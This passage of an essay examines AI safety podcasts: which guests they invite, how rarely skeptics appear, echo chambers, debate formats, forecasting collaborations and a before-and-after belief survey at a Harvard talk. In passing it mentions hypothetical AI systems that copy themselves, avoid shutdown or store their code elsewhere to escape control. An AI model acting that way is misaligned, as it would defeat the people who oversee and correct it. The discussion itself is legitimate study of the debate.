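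Hosts can use this hypothesis to excuse almost any audience figure, since even one with 500 listeners can say that one of them might be Joe Rogan's producer. A researcher could test the hypothesis by comparing transcripts to see whether explanations that became common on large shows had appeared on small ones first. The order alone wouldn't prove much, because authors promoting a book often visit small and large shows within the same few weeks. One commenter on Abramovitch's ranking suggested counting the collaborations, talks and media mentions that follow a channel's success, and any podcast could do the same for its guests. Asking the people who book guests would be more direct. Bartlett's producers presumably remember where they first came across the AI experts they invited, and whether they listened to an AI safety podcast before the interviews.

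## Who is invited, and how often critics appear

The people who choose guests for AI safety podcasts decide which disagreements their audiences hear. Nobody seems to have published a count of these guests by viewpoint, but the episode lists of The 80,000 Hours Podcast and AXRP are complete enough for a count covering about eight months.

### A count of guests

A guest counts as a skeptic, an AI ethics researcher or an accelerationist only if they have publicly stated that view. Working at an AI company or opposing a particular law doesn't make someone an accelerationist. The count covers new interviews released from 10 December 2025 to 6 August 2026. It excludes reruns, compilations, readings of articles and episodes in which a host speaks alone.

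80,000 Hours released 39 episodes in that time, but only 21 were new interviews with a named guest. One of those had two guests, making 22 people in total. Filan interviewed four people on *AXRP*.

| Show | Skeptics | AI ethics researchers | Accelerationists | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 80,000 Hours Podcast | 0 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 (Dean Ball) |
| AXRP | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

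Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is skeptical of regulation and argues that rules made too early could lock society into a bad political and economic order. But he also thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and he calls AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 and supported its successor in 2025. Someone can want to delay regulation without wanting AI to advance faster, though a listener who campaigns for a pause may see little difference between the two.

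The months after the count look much the same. By late November 80,000 Hours had released at least seven more interviews, with eight guests, including Julian Gewirtz, a historian who advised President Biden on China. None of the eight was a clear critic. The show notes call one of them, Simon Goldstein, an "AI ethics and safety researcher", but his subject is how to keep AI systems from disempowering people, not present harm. He argues that they would have less reason to do so if they had an income and some legal rights.

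A host who invited a critic one time in ten would still have about a 10% chance of going 22 guests without one, and about a 4% chance of going 30. The show's usual rate may therefore be above zero, but it's probably below one in ten.

Four guests are too few to show anything about AXRP, but Filan lists 58 interviews from the show's launch to February 2026, mostly with people who do technical research on AI safety. The nearest to a skeptic may be Quintin Pope, who came on to discuss shard theory, an account of how trained systems acquire values. Pope thinks alignment is much easier than most of the field believes. He debated this with Liron Shapira in 2023, and Shapira re-released the debate on *Doom Debates* in March 2026.

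For the other three shows there are only examples, so percentages can't be given. Doom Debates clearly has the most critics. In May 2026 it released a debate with Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who wants to build AGI even faster. Shapira also debated an accelerationist known as lumpenspace on the show, who gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and is fine with that outcome. Shapira has also published a 2023 debate with Beff Jezos and other "effective accelerationists". Not every guest is an opponent. Kevin Zhu, who runs an AI research programme and appeared in June 2026, would pause AI today.

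The Future of Life Institute Podcast mostly had guests who share the institute's concerns. In May 2026 it featured the institute's own chief executive, Anthony Aguirre. Two weeks later it featured Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who talked about AI companions, self-harm and sexualised chatbots. Another guest, Claire Boine, talked about companions that trap users through addictive design. It is unclear whether Toscano and Boine count as critics. Both discussed present harms, but nothing in the descriptions suggests that either objected to the institute's interest in extinction. Toscano's family-centred, Catholic approach may still appeal to conservatives whom the usual guests don't reach.

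The Cognitive Revolution is the hardest podcast to assess. One of its guests was Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, but a single guest is little evidence of whom else the host, Nathan Labenz, invites.

### Three kinds of disagreement

A show without critics can still include plenty of disagreement. People who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how soon it might happen and which methods would prevent it. Some critics doubt that the danger is real. Others question whether extinction is the right subject, either because AI is already harming people or because the money spent on the question could be spent fighting malaria.

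Nearly all the disagreement on The 80,000 Hours Podcast is about timing and methods, and some of it is sharp. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that teaching AI systems good values could get everyone killed, and that developers should train the systems only to defer to people. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, came on partly to explain where he disagrees with "doomers".

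Toby Ord belongs with them. He is an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, and he has used the 80,000 Hours podcast to question how much companies gain by making their models larger. He returned in August 2026 to discuss where AGI timelines go wrong. A listener who had heard only confident forecasts would learn something from his doubts about them, but he does not dispute the danger.

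The show's first debate was also between people who agreed on the basics, and both favoured slowing down AI development. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future, argued that AI seizing power is the more likely and worse catastrophe. Tom Davidson thought that a small group using AI to seize power was a comparable danger.

Some criticism is about how the field behaves. In November 2026 Rob Wiblin reposted an interview from another podcast, NonZero, in which Jeremie Harris criticised Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Harris claimed that the funder had discouraged outsiders from briefing officials in Washington about AI. Reposting the interview took some independence, and the notes included a warning that others might remember the history differently. But Harris is not a skeptic of AI risk. He has said that he expected everyone to be dead by now.

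Doom Debates is where listeners are most likely to hear that the danger isn't real, but even its critics hold several different positions. Lumpenspace accepts a substantial chance that AI will replace humanity but doesn't think that would be bad, so his disagreement with the host, Liron Shapira, is partly about values. Shapira has also debated John Alioto, an engineer who accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of violent rhetoric, a criticism that someone who expects a catastrophe could share.

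The objection that extinction is the wrong subject is the hardest to find on these five shows. It comes up more on *Into AI Safety*, a small podcast that Haimes describes as a way for people of any background to join discussions about AI. In June 2024 Haimes released a three-hour interview with Igor Krawczuk, a machine learning researcher then about to finish his doctorate. Haimes later recommended the interview to listeners interested in exclusion and echo chambers in AI safety.

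According to its chapter list, Into AI Safety's episode *Scaling Democracy w/ (Dr.) Igor Krawczuk* covers alignment, how AI might do harm and who is represented in AI. It also includes about 20 minutes on eugenics and an eight-minute aside on Yudkowsky, the forum LessWrong and effective altruism. The notes link to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics. Better evidence about what AI can do wouldn't settle questions about which people a field excludes or where its ideas came from.

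Haimes also interviewed the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the argument that AI systems will improve themselves until they become superintelligent. He said such arguments had diverted hundreds of millions of dollars from proven ways of helping people, and that poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism deserved more attention.

Tom Reed, a host at 80,000 Hours, later made a related technical argument on his own show. He said that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce superintelligence in most fields, because AI systems need practice in the real world and the necessary data don't yet exist. Listeners to The 80,000 Hours Podcast could hear doubts about an intelligence explosion from one of its hosts, but they were much less likely to hear Thorstad's conclusion that the money should go elsewhere.

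Into AI Safety has a tiny audience by comparison. On Castbox, one of many podcast apps, it had four subscribers.

### The guests one commenter asked for

Yarrow Bouchard, who had complained on the EA Forum that The 80,000 Hours Podcast lacked outside views, suggested guests. The three best known were François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. In case they were hard to get, Bouchard also suggested Jeff Hawkins of the company Numenta and Edan Meyer, an academic who could represent views like Sutton's. Bouchard thought Ord's episode on scaling was excellent, because someone so central to effective altruism was questioning trends that many of its members took for granted.

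As of July 2026, the 80,000 Hours guest index, which covered 277 episodes, listed none of the five. It also didn't list Gebru, Thorstad, the linguist Emily Bender, or Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually. It did include at least one doubter, Robin Hanson, an economist who has long argued against a sudden intelligence explosion.

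Doubting that language models will lead to AGI is mostly a disagreement about methods, but some of the researchers Bouchard named would bring other disagreements too. LeCun has also dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and shouldn't resist, which brings him closer to the accelerationists. Chollet's best-known objections are about what language models can learn, so he might sound more like Ord than LeCun.

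The suggestion is also dated. After AI's rapid progress in 2026, it is much harder to argue that language models are about to stall than it was when Bouchard wrote. Sutton and LeCun would now be most useful for their views on what very capable AI would do and whether people should fear it.

Bouchard made the request in November 2025, in the discussion where Wiblin said he needed more unexpected guests. The count started three weeks later, but it is an imperfect test of whether he found them, because the team had recorded at least seven of the 21 interviews by the day he replied, including Ball's in September and David Duvenaud's in August. The other 14 interviews had 15 guests, and none was a clear critic or a doubtful case.

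Some guests were unexpected in other ways. Samuel Charap discussed how a ceasefire in Ukraine might lead to a larger war, and Jasmine Sun talked about what people building AI really believe. These episodes may have helped with the complaint that the show was repetitive, but they did less for a listener who wanted to hear someone reject the show's main argument.

### Why critics seldom appear

AXRP's subject largely explains why few critics appear on the show. Filan interviews people about papers on reducing existential risk, and somebody who thinks the risk is imaginary is unlikely to have written one, so LeCun, for example, would be a somewhat odd guest.

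But critics write papers too, and Thorstad has published two that would suit AXRP's format. One, in *Philosophical Studies*, argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the other discusses the limits of a mathematical argument that AI systems will tend to seek power. When Filan interviewed Eli Lifland about *AI 2027* in August 2026, the episode notes linked to a long critique of its forecasts by a blogger called titotal, and to a reply. Listeners could read the critique, but the guest was one of the people whose work it criticised.

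The subject is a weaker explanation for The 80,000 Hours Podcast's choice of guests, because a show that covers Ukraine and mirror-image bacteria could also invite Gebru. Its purpose may matter more. In autumn 2026 Wiblin made an episode urging staff at AI companies to reconsider whether their jobs were the best way to do good, and he assumed that some of them were listening. Those listeners may learn more from two specialists arguing about how to slow AI down than from a guest who sees no reason to. An official who is new to AI might need to hear from that guest first.

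Critics also turn invitations down. The best evidence is Shapira's estimate that only about one opponent in ten accepts, but it may not apply to other hosts, because guests on Doom Debates have to defend a position against a practised opponent, which is harder than giving a friendly two-hour interview. Bouchard's post linked to podcast clips of Chollet, Sutton and LeCun, so all three had been willing to talk on other shows, and both Krawczuk and Thorstad accepted invitations from a show with hardly any audience. It isn't public whether Wiblin or his colleagues invited any of the five people Bouchard named. If they invited all five and all five refused, the complaint would be unfair.

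Hosts also book people they know. Four of the 22 guests on The 80,000 Hours Podcast were Will MacAskill, Benjamin Todd, Toby Ord and Spencer Greenberg, who had already made at least 17 appearances between them. MacAskill and Todd founded 80,000 Hours. In the autumn the hosts interviewed Max Nadeau and Luke Muehlhauser, who both work for the organisation's largest funder.

The same guests also move between shows, so a listener who subscribes to several for a range of views will often hear the same person twice. Duvenaud talked to the Future of Life Institute in December 2025 about how people could lose power without an AI takeover, and The 80,000 Hours Podcast released an interview with him on the same theme five weeks later. He had already been on AXRP. Davidson has been on both AXRP and The 80,000 Hours Podcast. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute reposted Labenz's interview with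 Kidd, who has also been on Into AI Safety.

The overlap could be due to the small size of the AI safety field as well as to friendship. A host who wants an expert on gradual disempowerment has few people to choose from. Duvenaud co-wrote the paper that made the idea well known, so three hosts who had never met would probably still have found him. The field's size can't explain the missing critics, because there are many of them and most work outside it. Personal networks explain their absence better. A host who asks past guests for suggestions will mostly get the names of people those guests respect, and may never hear of, for example, a sociologist in Lagos who thinks the discussion is a distraction.

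Some hosts may also believe that giving weak arguments two hours of airtime would mislead people. None of the five shows' hosts seems to have given this as a reason for turning anyone away, so the evidence is indirect. In April 2026 Wiblin made an episode about critics of the AI company Anthropic and called all three of their charges "mediocre arguments dressed up as hard truths". Another 80,000 Hours episode that month was meant to correct a statistic about AI not working that had "misled millions". A host who thinks an argument is weak or misleading has an obvious motive to answer it himself rather than invite someone to repeat it.

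Still, a host with a low opinion of critics may invite them anyway. Shapira thinks his opponents are badly wrong, yet he has built a show around them. He hopes to raise the standard of debate, which he couldn't do by talking only to allies. He also has more incentive to invite critics than Filan does. A good argument with an accelerationist makes a successful episode of Doom Debates even if neither side changes its mind, whereas on AXRP it would replace a research interview that Filan's listeners came for.

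The shift towards solo episodes leaves fewer places for guests of any kind. Eighteen of the 39 episodes that 80,000 Hours released during the count had no new named guest, and the proportion was higher in November 2026. Of eight releases between 5 and 24 November, only the conversation with Gewirtz was a new interview by the show's own hosts. The others were three solo episodes, a set of lectures by Paul Christiano, a rerun, a repost from NonZero and a guide to older episodes. Solo episodes let the team respond within days to a new report or an election, and hosts can still describe critics' arguments fairly, but critics aren't there to correct a host who answers the wrong argument.

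## Whether disagreement on air tests the listener's view

A critic on a safety podcast can test listeners' views only if those listeners play the episode and take the critic seriously. Neither is certain. Selective exposure, the tendency to seek out sources that agree with us, affects which episodes people play as well as which shows they follow. A subscriber who finds skeptics irritating can skip the interview and return for the next episode.

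### Missing critics and distrusted critics

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another much more than they trust outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for that distrust.

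A podcast host who finds her guests through people she knows could create a bubble without intending to. Her listeners would miss the skeptics' arguments and might also become overconfident. Nguyen compares this overconfidence to reading several copies of the same newspaper and treating each one as further evidence. Someone who hears David Duvenaud on three safety podcasts may feel as if they have heard three experts agree. But nobody has taught these listeners to distrust skeptics, so a good interview with a skeptic could give them the arguments they had missed.

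In a podcast echo chamber, the host would explain away critics' disagreement before listeners heard any of it, perhaps by saying that critics take money from AI companies or can't face the truth. When a critic came on and said the danger was exaggerated, listeners would hear what the host had predicted and might trust the host more. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. It explains how adding a critic can burst a bubble but leave an echo chamber unchanged or even strengthen it.

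Some of the language around these shows could have that effect. The blurb for Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, in which Donal O'Doherty interviews Shapira, suggests that AI boosters may be "just serving sophisticated cope", meaning clever arguments people use to comfort themselves. Critics use similar language. Marc Andreessen told Lex Fridman that the case for existential risk was closer to religion than to science because nobody could test it.

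Neither remark proves there is an echo chamber. Shapira keeps inviting boosters to answer him, and some distrust is reasonable, for example when a guest's income depends on selling AI. To find out whether there is one, a researcher would have to measure how much listeners trust critics, and nobody seems to have done that for AI safety podcasts.

Distrustful people may also be easier to reach than Nguyen suggests. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conversations with an AI substantially and durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even when people thought they were talking to a human. But an interview with a critic is a much weaker intervention, because the guest has to address thousands of people at once, while the AI answered each person's own reasons. A listener who distrusts the critic can also turn the interview off.

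### Both sides on the Lex Fridman Podcast

The Lex Fridman Podcast has interviewed many people on each side. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from nearly all of the show's first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models analysed each argument separately and a third combined their answers. The models identified each conclusion, sorted the premises behind it into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements, and filled in premises that the speaker had left unstated.

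Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. One guest could supply several conclusions, and some people supplied both optimistic and pessimistic ones, so these figures don't show how many guests held each view. An optimistic conclusion also didn't have to come from a skeptic. The roboticist Sergey Levine said that today's systems cause trouble mainly because they are unreliable or misused, not because they are too capable. The models classified that as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety of AI systems.

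The even balance on Fridman's show doesn't give a share of critics to compare with the 0 of 22 on The 80,000 Hours Podcast. It is an example of what one general-interest show can broadcast and doesn't show what is typical of safety podcasts.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models judged whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair. The two sides mostly give opposite answers to the same question about existential risk, since the models judged 82% of these pairs incompatible, compared with 37% for AI's effects on jobs and 26% for its effects on human relationships.

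They disagree mainly about how AI works and what will happen. In an average pair, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causal claims and 26% were about forecasts. Values made up 11%, and facts about the present or past made up 19%, even though such facts were 39% of the premises. A host who only checked guests' facts would therefore miss most of the dispute.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They checked only whether the models had extracted each speaker's argument correctly. They did not check the later judgements about which pairs of arguments contradict each other.

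#### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs comes from Fridman's separate 2024 interviews with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concluded that people exaggerate AI's catastrophic risks and can manage them by developing the technology gradually, while Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. The models identified three basic disagreements behind the dispute.

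| Disagreement | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| How AI will develop | Superintelligence will emerge gradually, so developers can add safeguards as they go | Systems will keep improving, begin to modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people |
| Whether people could recover from a failure | Many groups will build AI, and good systems can be used against rogue ones | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance |
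| Whether history is a guide | People have always found countermeasures to new technologies | That pattern covers only mistakes people could recover from |

Four more disagreements follow from the first, according to the models. LeCun pointed out that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them for decades, without first having a general theory of safety. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. He added that a system able to rewrite itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could guarantee how it would behave.

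LeCun and Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, so they aren't arguing about values. Their first disagreement is less of a contradiction than the models made it seem, because AI could improve gradually, as LeCun expects, and still end up modifying itself, as Yampolskiy expects. If so, agreeing about speed wouldn't settle whether anyone can verify that such a system is safe.

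LeCun and Yampolskiy could have cleared this up if they had appeared together. LeCun might have said that nobody guarantees a turbojet will never fail, so a guarantee is the wrong standard. Yampolskiy might have asked what countermeasure would remain after people had lost control. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that a real exchange could remove some disagreements and reveal others. Only listeners who played both of Fridman's episodes could compare the two cases, and they had to work out for themselves where one man's argument applied to the other's.

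### An interview, an argument with the host and a debate

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made much the same case in a long interview and in a debate within a few months of each other, which allows a comparison of the two formats.

In September 2025 Wiblin interviewed Ball for The 80,000 Hours Podcast. Ball argued against early rules on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to regulate it well. The episode's written summary presents his case fairly and at length, including the exceptions he allows, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and his alternative. He would regulate companies by their research spending rather than models by the computing power used to train them, and he would supervise the companies much as governments supervise banks.

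In the published highlights, Wiblin mostly helps Ball explain himself by asking for examples, finishing a thought or agreeing. Highlights are meant to showcase the guest, so they probably understate how often Wiblin objected. Still, the format is good at giving the critic time to build a whole position, but it may leave listeners to find the flaws themselves.

A sympathetic interview with a worried guest gives critics' views much less of a hearing. About 34 minutes of O'Doherty's conversation with Shapira went to debunking arguments against doom. Listeners heard those arguments from Shapira, who puts the chance of AI annihilation at 50%.

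#### When the host argues back

Shapira argued the other side himself when he interviewed the YouTuber behind Asian Dad Energy, who had made a video called *AI Doomerism Is Getting Out of Control*. The guest stated his premise in his own words, that AI parrots intelligence and can't come up with anything truly new. The show notes link to a clear, direct counterexample: an OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

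But it counters only that premise. A machine that can disprove a conjecture might still be easy to control, so a listener who gave up the guest's view of creativity would not yet have a reason to adopt the host's view of extinction. Shapira also debates these questions constantly, so a listener could easily mistake a guest's inexperience for a weakness in the skeptics' position.

A critic who is present can at least correct the host if he misrepresents the critic's views. At the start of his debate with the accelerationist lumpenspace, Shapira suggested that lumpenspace would agree that "the arc of intelligence bends toward morality", but lumpenspace said no before Shapira could continue.

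This format can be hard to distinguish from a debate. When Shapira debated the economist Robin Hanson, some listeners said it seemed more like an interview because he asked so many questions about Hanson's worldview. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he added arguments he had thought of after the debate, which Hanson was no longer there to answer.

#### Tegmark against Ball

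In autumn 2025 Ball debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on the Doom Debates episode *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Shapira introduced the motion, which came from a public statement by the institute and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Ball opened by saying that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want. He imagined a system that had solved the great open problems in mathematics and was a better lawyer and programmer than any human, but threatened nobody. Tegmark had a good answer. He said the law wouldn't need to define superintelligence, because it could list unacceptable harms and make companies show that their systems won't cause them. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requiring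 drug companies to run trials.

Ball noticed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban, and complained in his closing remarks that Tegmark had spent little time defending the original statement. Listeners could hear a position shift under pressure, which rarely happens when a host interviews someone they agree with.

Ball next argued that people who stand to lose from AI would capture the regulator. He thought a panel with union representatives and other interest groups might block a useful model because it would displace jobs, even if nobody on the panel thought it would take over the world. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He proposed starting with one light requirement, that companies make a quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the American government. This only partly answers Ball, because Tegmark didn't explain what would stop later politicians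 from adding more requirements.

Tegmark mostly did not address another of Ball's worries. Ball argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. A ban would therefore give the work to one authorised group, perhaps a cartel of governments, and he thought that could be dangerous too. Ball returned to this near the end, when he named tyranny as his worst fear, but the closing statements followed almost immediately.

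The debate was no better than an interview at catching factual errors. Tegmark said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, and neither of the others corrected him. The real total was around 10,000 children worldwide, and very few of them were American, because the FDA had refused to approve the drug. The true story would have been a better argument for his proposal. Shapira made a smaller mistake when he summed up the two men's estimates of the chance of doom, giving Ball's as 0.1% when Ball had said about 0.01%.

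Someone who heard only the debate would learn which of Ball's objections survived a challenge, but would learn much less about what he wanted to do instead. Labenz re-released the debate on The Cognitive Revolution as *Superintelligence*, and many people heard it there.

Other hosts have tried to combine the strengths of interviews and debates. In *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, the former poker champion Liv Boeree hosted what she calls an "anti-debate" between Ball and Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. They first held an ordinary debate, then each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for a solution both could accept. Listeners can then check whether a critic's opponent has understood him, which interviews and ordinary debates don't reliably show.

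Splitting the argument into separate claims also helps. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Shapira (2026) defended three claims separately at LessOnline, a June 2026 conference in Berkeley for readers and writers of rationalist blogs: that godlike AI is coming soon, that developers won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned superintelligence would lead to a lethal outcome. Attendees took turns challenging each claim, and the audience voted on when to replace the challenger. Because the challengers were conference attendees, listeners heard more objections from within the rationalist community than from outside it.

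### Whether debate hardens both sides

People often object that public argument only entrenches the views people already hold. If so, a debate could leave listeners more divided than two separate interviews would. The best evidence on whether this happens with AI comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material,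 made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

The worried group and the skeptics moved only slightly towards each other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their estimates, though each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

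If that much careful work barely changed the experts' forecasts, a two-hour podcast is unlikely to change its guests' minds. It might do more for a listener who has no settled view and no reputation to protect. The participants were also chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people.

The collaboration was much more successful at explaining the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. They differed on how soon AI would far exceed human ability in everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was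 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the skeptics.

The two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. A listener who knew only the figures for 2100 would think the skeptics saw almost no risk.

The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI do something dangerous, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Andreessen's complaint that nobody can test the case for existential risk is a cruder version of the same objection. Koçak and colleagues admit that their method has no separate category for such disputes and counts them as disagreements about values. A host who answers such a skeptic with another theoretical argument probably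 won't persuade them, and would do better to ask what demonstration would change their mind.

A good interviewer can present this kind of disagreement without staging a debate. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the researchers explained both groups' forecasts and said both might be wrong.

AI has since progressed faster than some skeptics forecast. In an earlier and larger tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). They were also less accurate than the specialists on three tests of language models. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the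 two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by then, which covered climate and other risks as well as AI. A safety podcast that invited these skeptics back could ask whether underestimating the speed of progress has changed their view of the danger.

Experts who work with their opponents normally converge only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars from various fields who had done this, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs and 24% reported none. Another 41% said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory holds. Podcast guests sometimes change their views too. In Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), Liam Robins, a mathematics student, put the chance of doom at 3% at the start and doubled his estimate by the end. He was unusually willing to reconsider,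 and his final estimate was still far below the host's.

Psychologists have tested the simpler question of whether a speaker should mention the other side at all. Near the end of the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers a radio talk arguing that the war with Japan would be long. Soldiers who had disagreed beforehand were more persuaded by a version that included opposing arguments, while those who already agreed responded better to a one-sided version. Later reviews found that raising objections generally helps a speaker who answers them, but can backfire if the speaker only mentions them. If podcasts work the same way, a host who wants to persuade skeptics has good reason to include their arguments, but a host whose listeners already agree may get a better response with a one-sided episode.

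## How much listening changes beliefs, and whose

Nobody seems to have published a study that measured listeners' beliefs before and after an AI safety podcast. Doom Debates has recorded a guest's estimate of the danger at the start and end of an episode, but not its listeners' estimates. Abramovitch's formula for ranking shows has no term for belief. The best available evidence comes from a public talk, experiments with short texts and headlines about AI risk, and research on how long persuasion lasts on other subjects.

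### An evening at Harvard

The closest study took place at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues beforehand. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Apart from the live audience, the event resembled an hour-long podcast with a well-prepared host.

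*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared attendees' answers to an anonymous poll before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both polls and could be matched.

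The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the median could only jump from one range to the next. Sixty-one percent of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| Had heard or read about the argument before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
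|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject, so only 16 of the 89 were new or nearly new to it. The +12 comes from nine people who raised their estimates, and the experts' −4 comes from two who lowered theirs.

The newcomers weren't necessarily unconvinced. They started about as worried as everyone else, since familiarity had no significant relationship with people's first estimates. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After it, the number who agreed rose only from 83 people to 85, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

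The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked the same question again right after a speaker argued for a higher answer. Anonymity reduces the social pressure to give a higher answer but doesn't remove it. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Another 40 people answered the first poll but couldn't be matched to a second. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the reported average rise is too high.

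Another problem with the familiarity groups is that Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known before it. People who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known only a little, which could explain part of the pattern in the table. Still, the general direction is plausible, because someone who has heard an argument many times has less to learn from hearing it again.

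### Why the mix of listeners matters

If newcomers change their minds more than experts do, the same episode could have very different average effects on audiences with different mixes of the two, because the average weights each group's change by its share of the audience.

Suppose 5% of a technical show's listeners have heard a little about AI risk, 15% a moderate amount and 50% a great deal, and the remaining 30% are experts. With the Harvard figures, their estimates would rise by 2.4 points on average:

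(0.05 × 12) + (0.15 × 10) + (0.50 × 3) + (0.30 × −4) = 2.4

Now suppose a general-interest show has an audience in which 60% have heard a little, 30% a moderate amount and 10% a great deal. Their estimates would rise by 10.5 points:

(0.60 × 12) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.10 × 3) = 10.5

Both audiences are invented, and the Harvard figures are too uncertain to predict any podcast's effect. The example only illustrates why the audience mix matters. Its result also depends on the two experts who changed their minds. If the true change among experts is zero, the technical show's figure rises to 3.6 points, and the ratio between the two shows' figures falls from more than four to about three.

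We also shouldn't expect a podcast to move the same listener by 12 points every week, because she doesn't stay a newcomer. After a few episodes she has heard a moderate amount, and after a year a great deal. A podcast that keeps the same subscribers will change their estimates less and less, however good its episodes are. It needs new listeners to keep changing many people's estimates, which is one reason to take Wiblin's interest in YouTube seriously.

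We can learn little about skeptics from the example, because it groups people by what they have heard rather than what they believe. David Thorstad and Robin Hanson, who know the arguments for AI risk very well and reject large parts of them, would be in the same groups as people who have worked on AI safety for ten years. At Harvard, people's first estimates didn't significantly predict who would change their answer, but even those with low estimates had been interested enough to come.

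### AI experts who don't know the arguments

Some advocates think that most skeptics haven't heard the case properly. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, concluded from many conversations with friends and family that their skepticism came from not understanding what the risks were. A survey of AI experts seems at first to support him.

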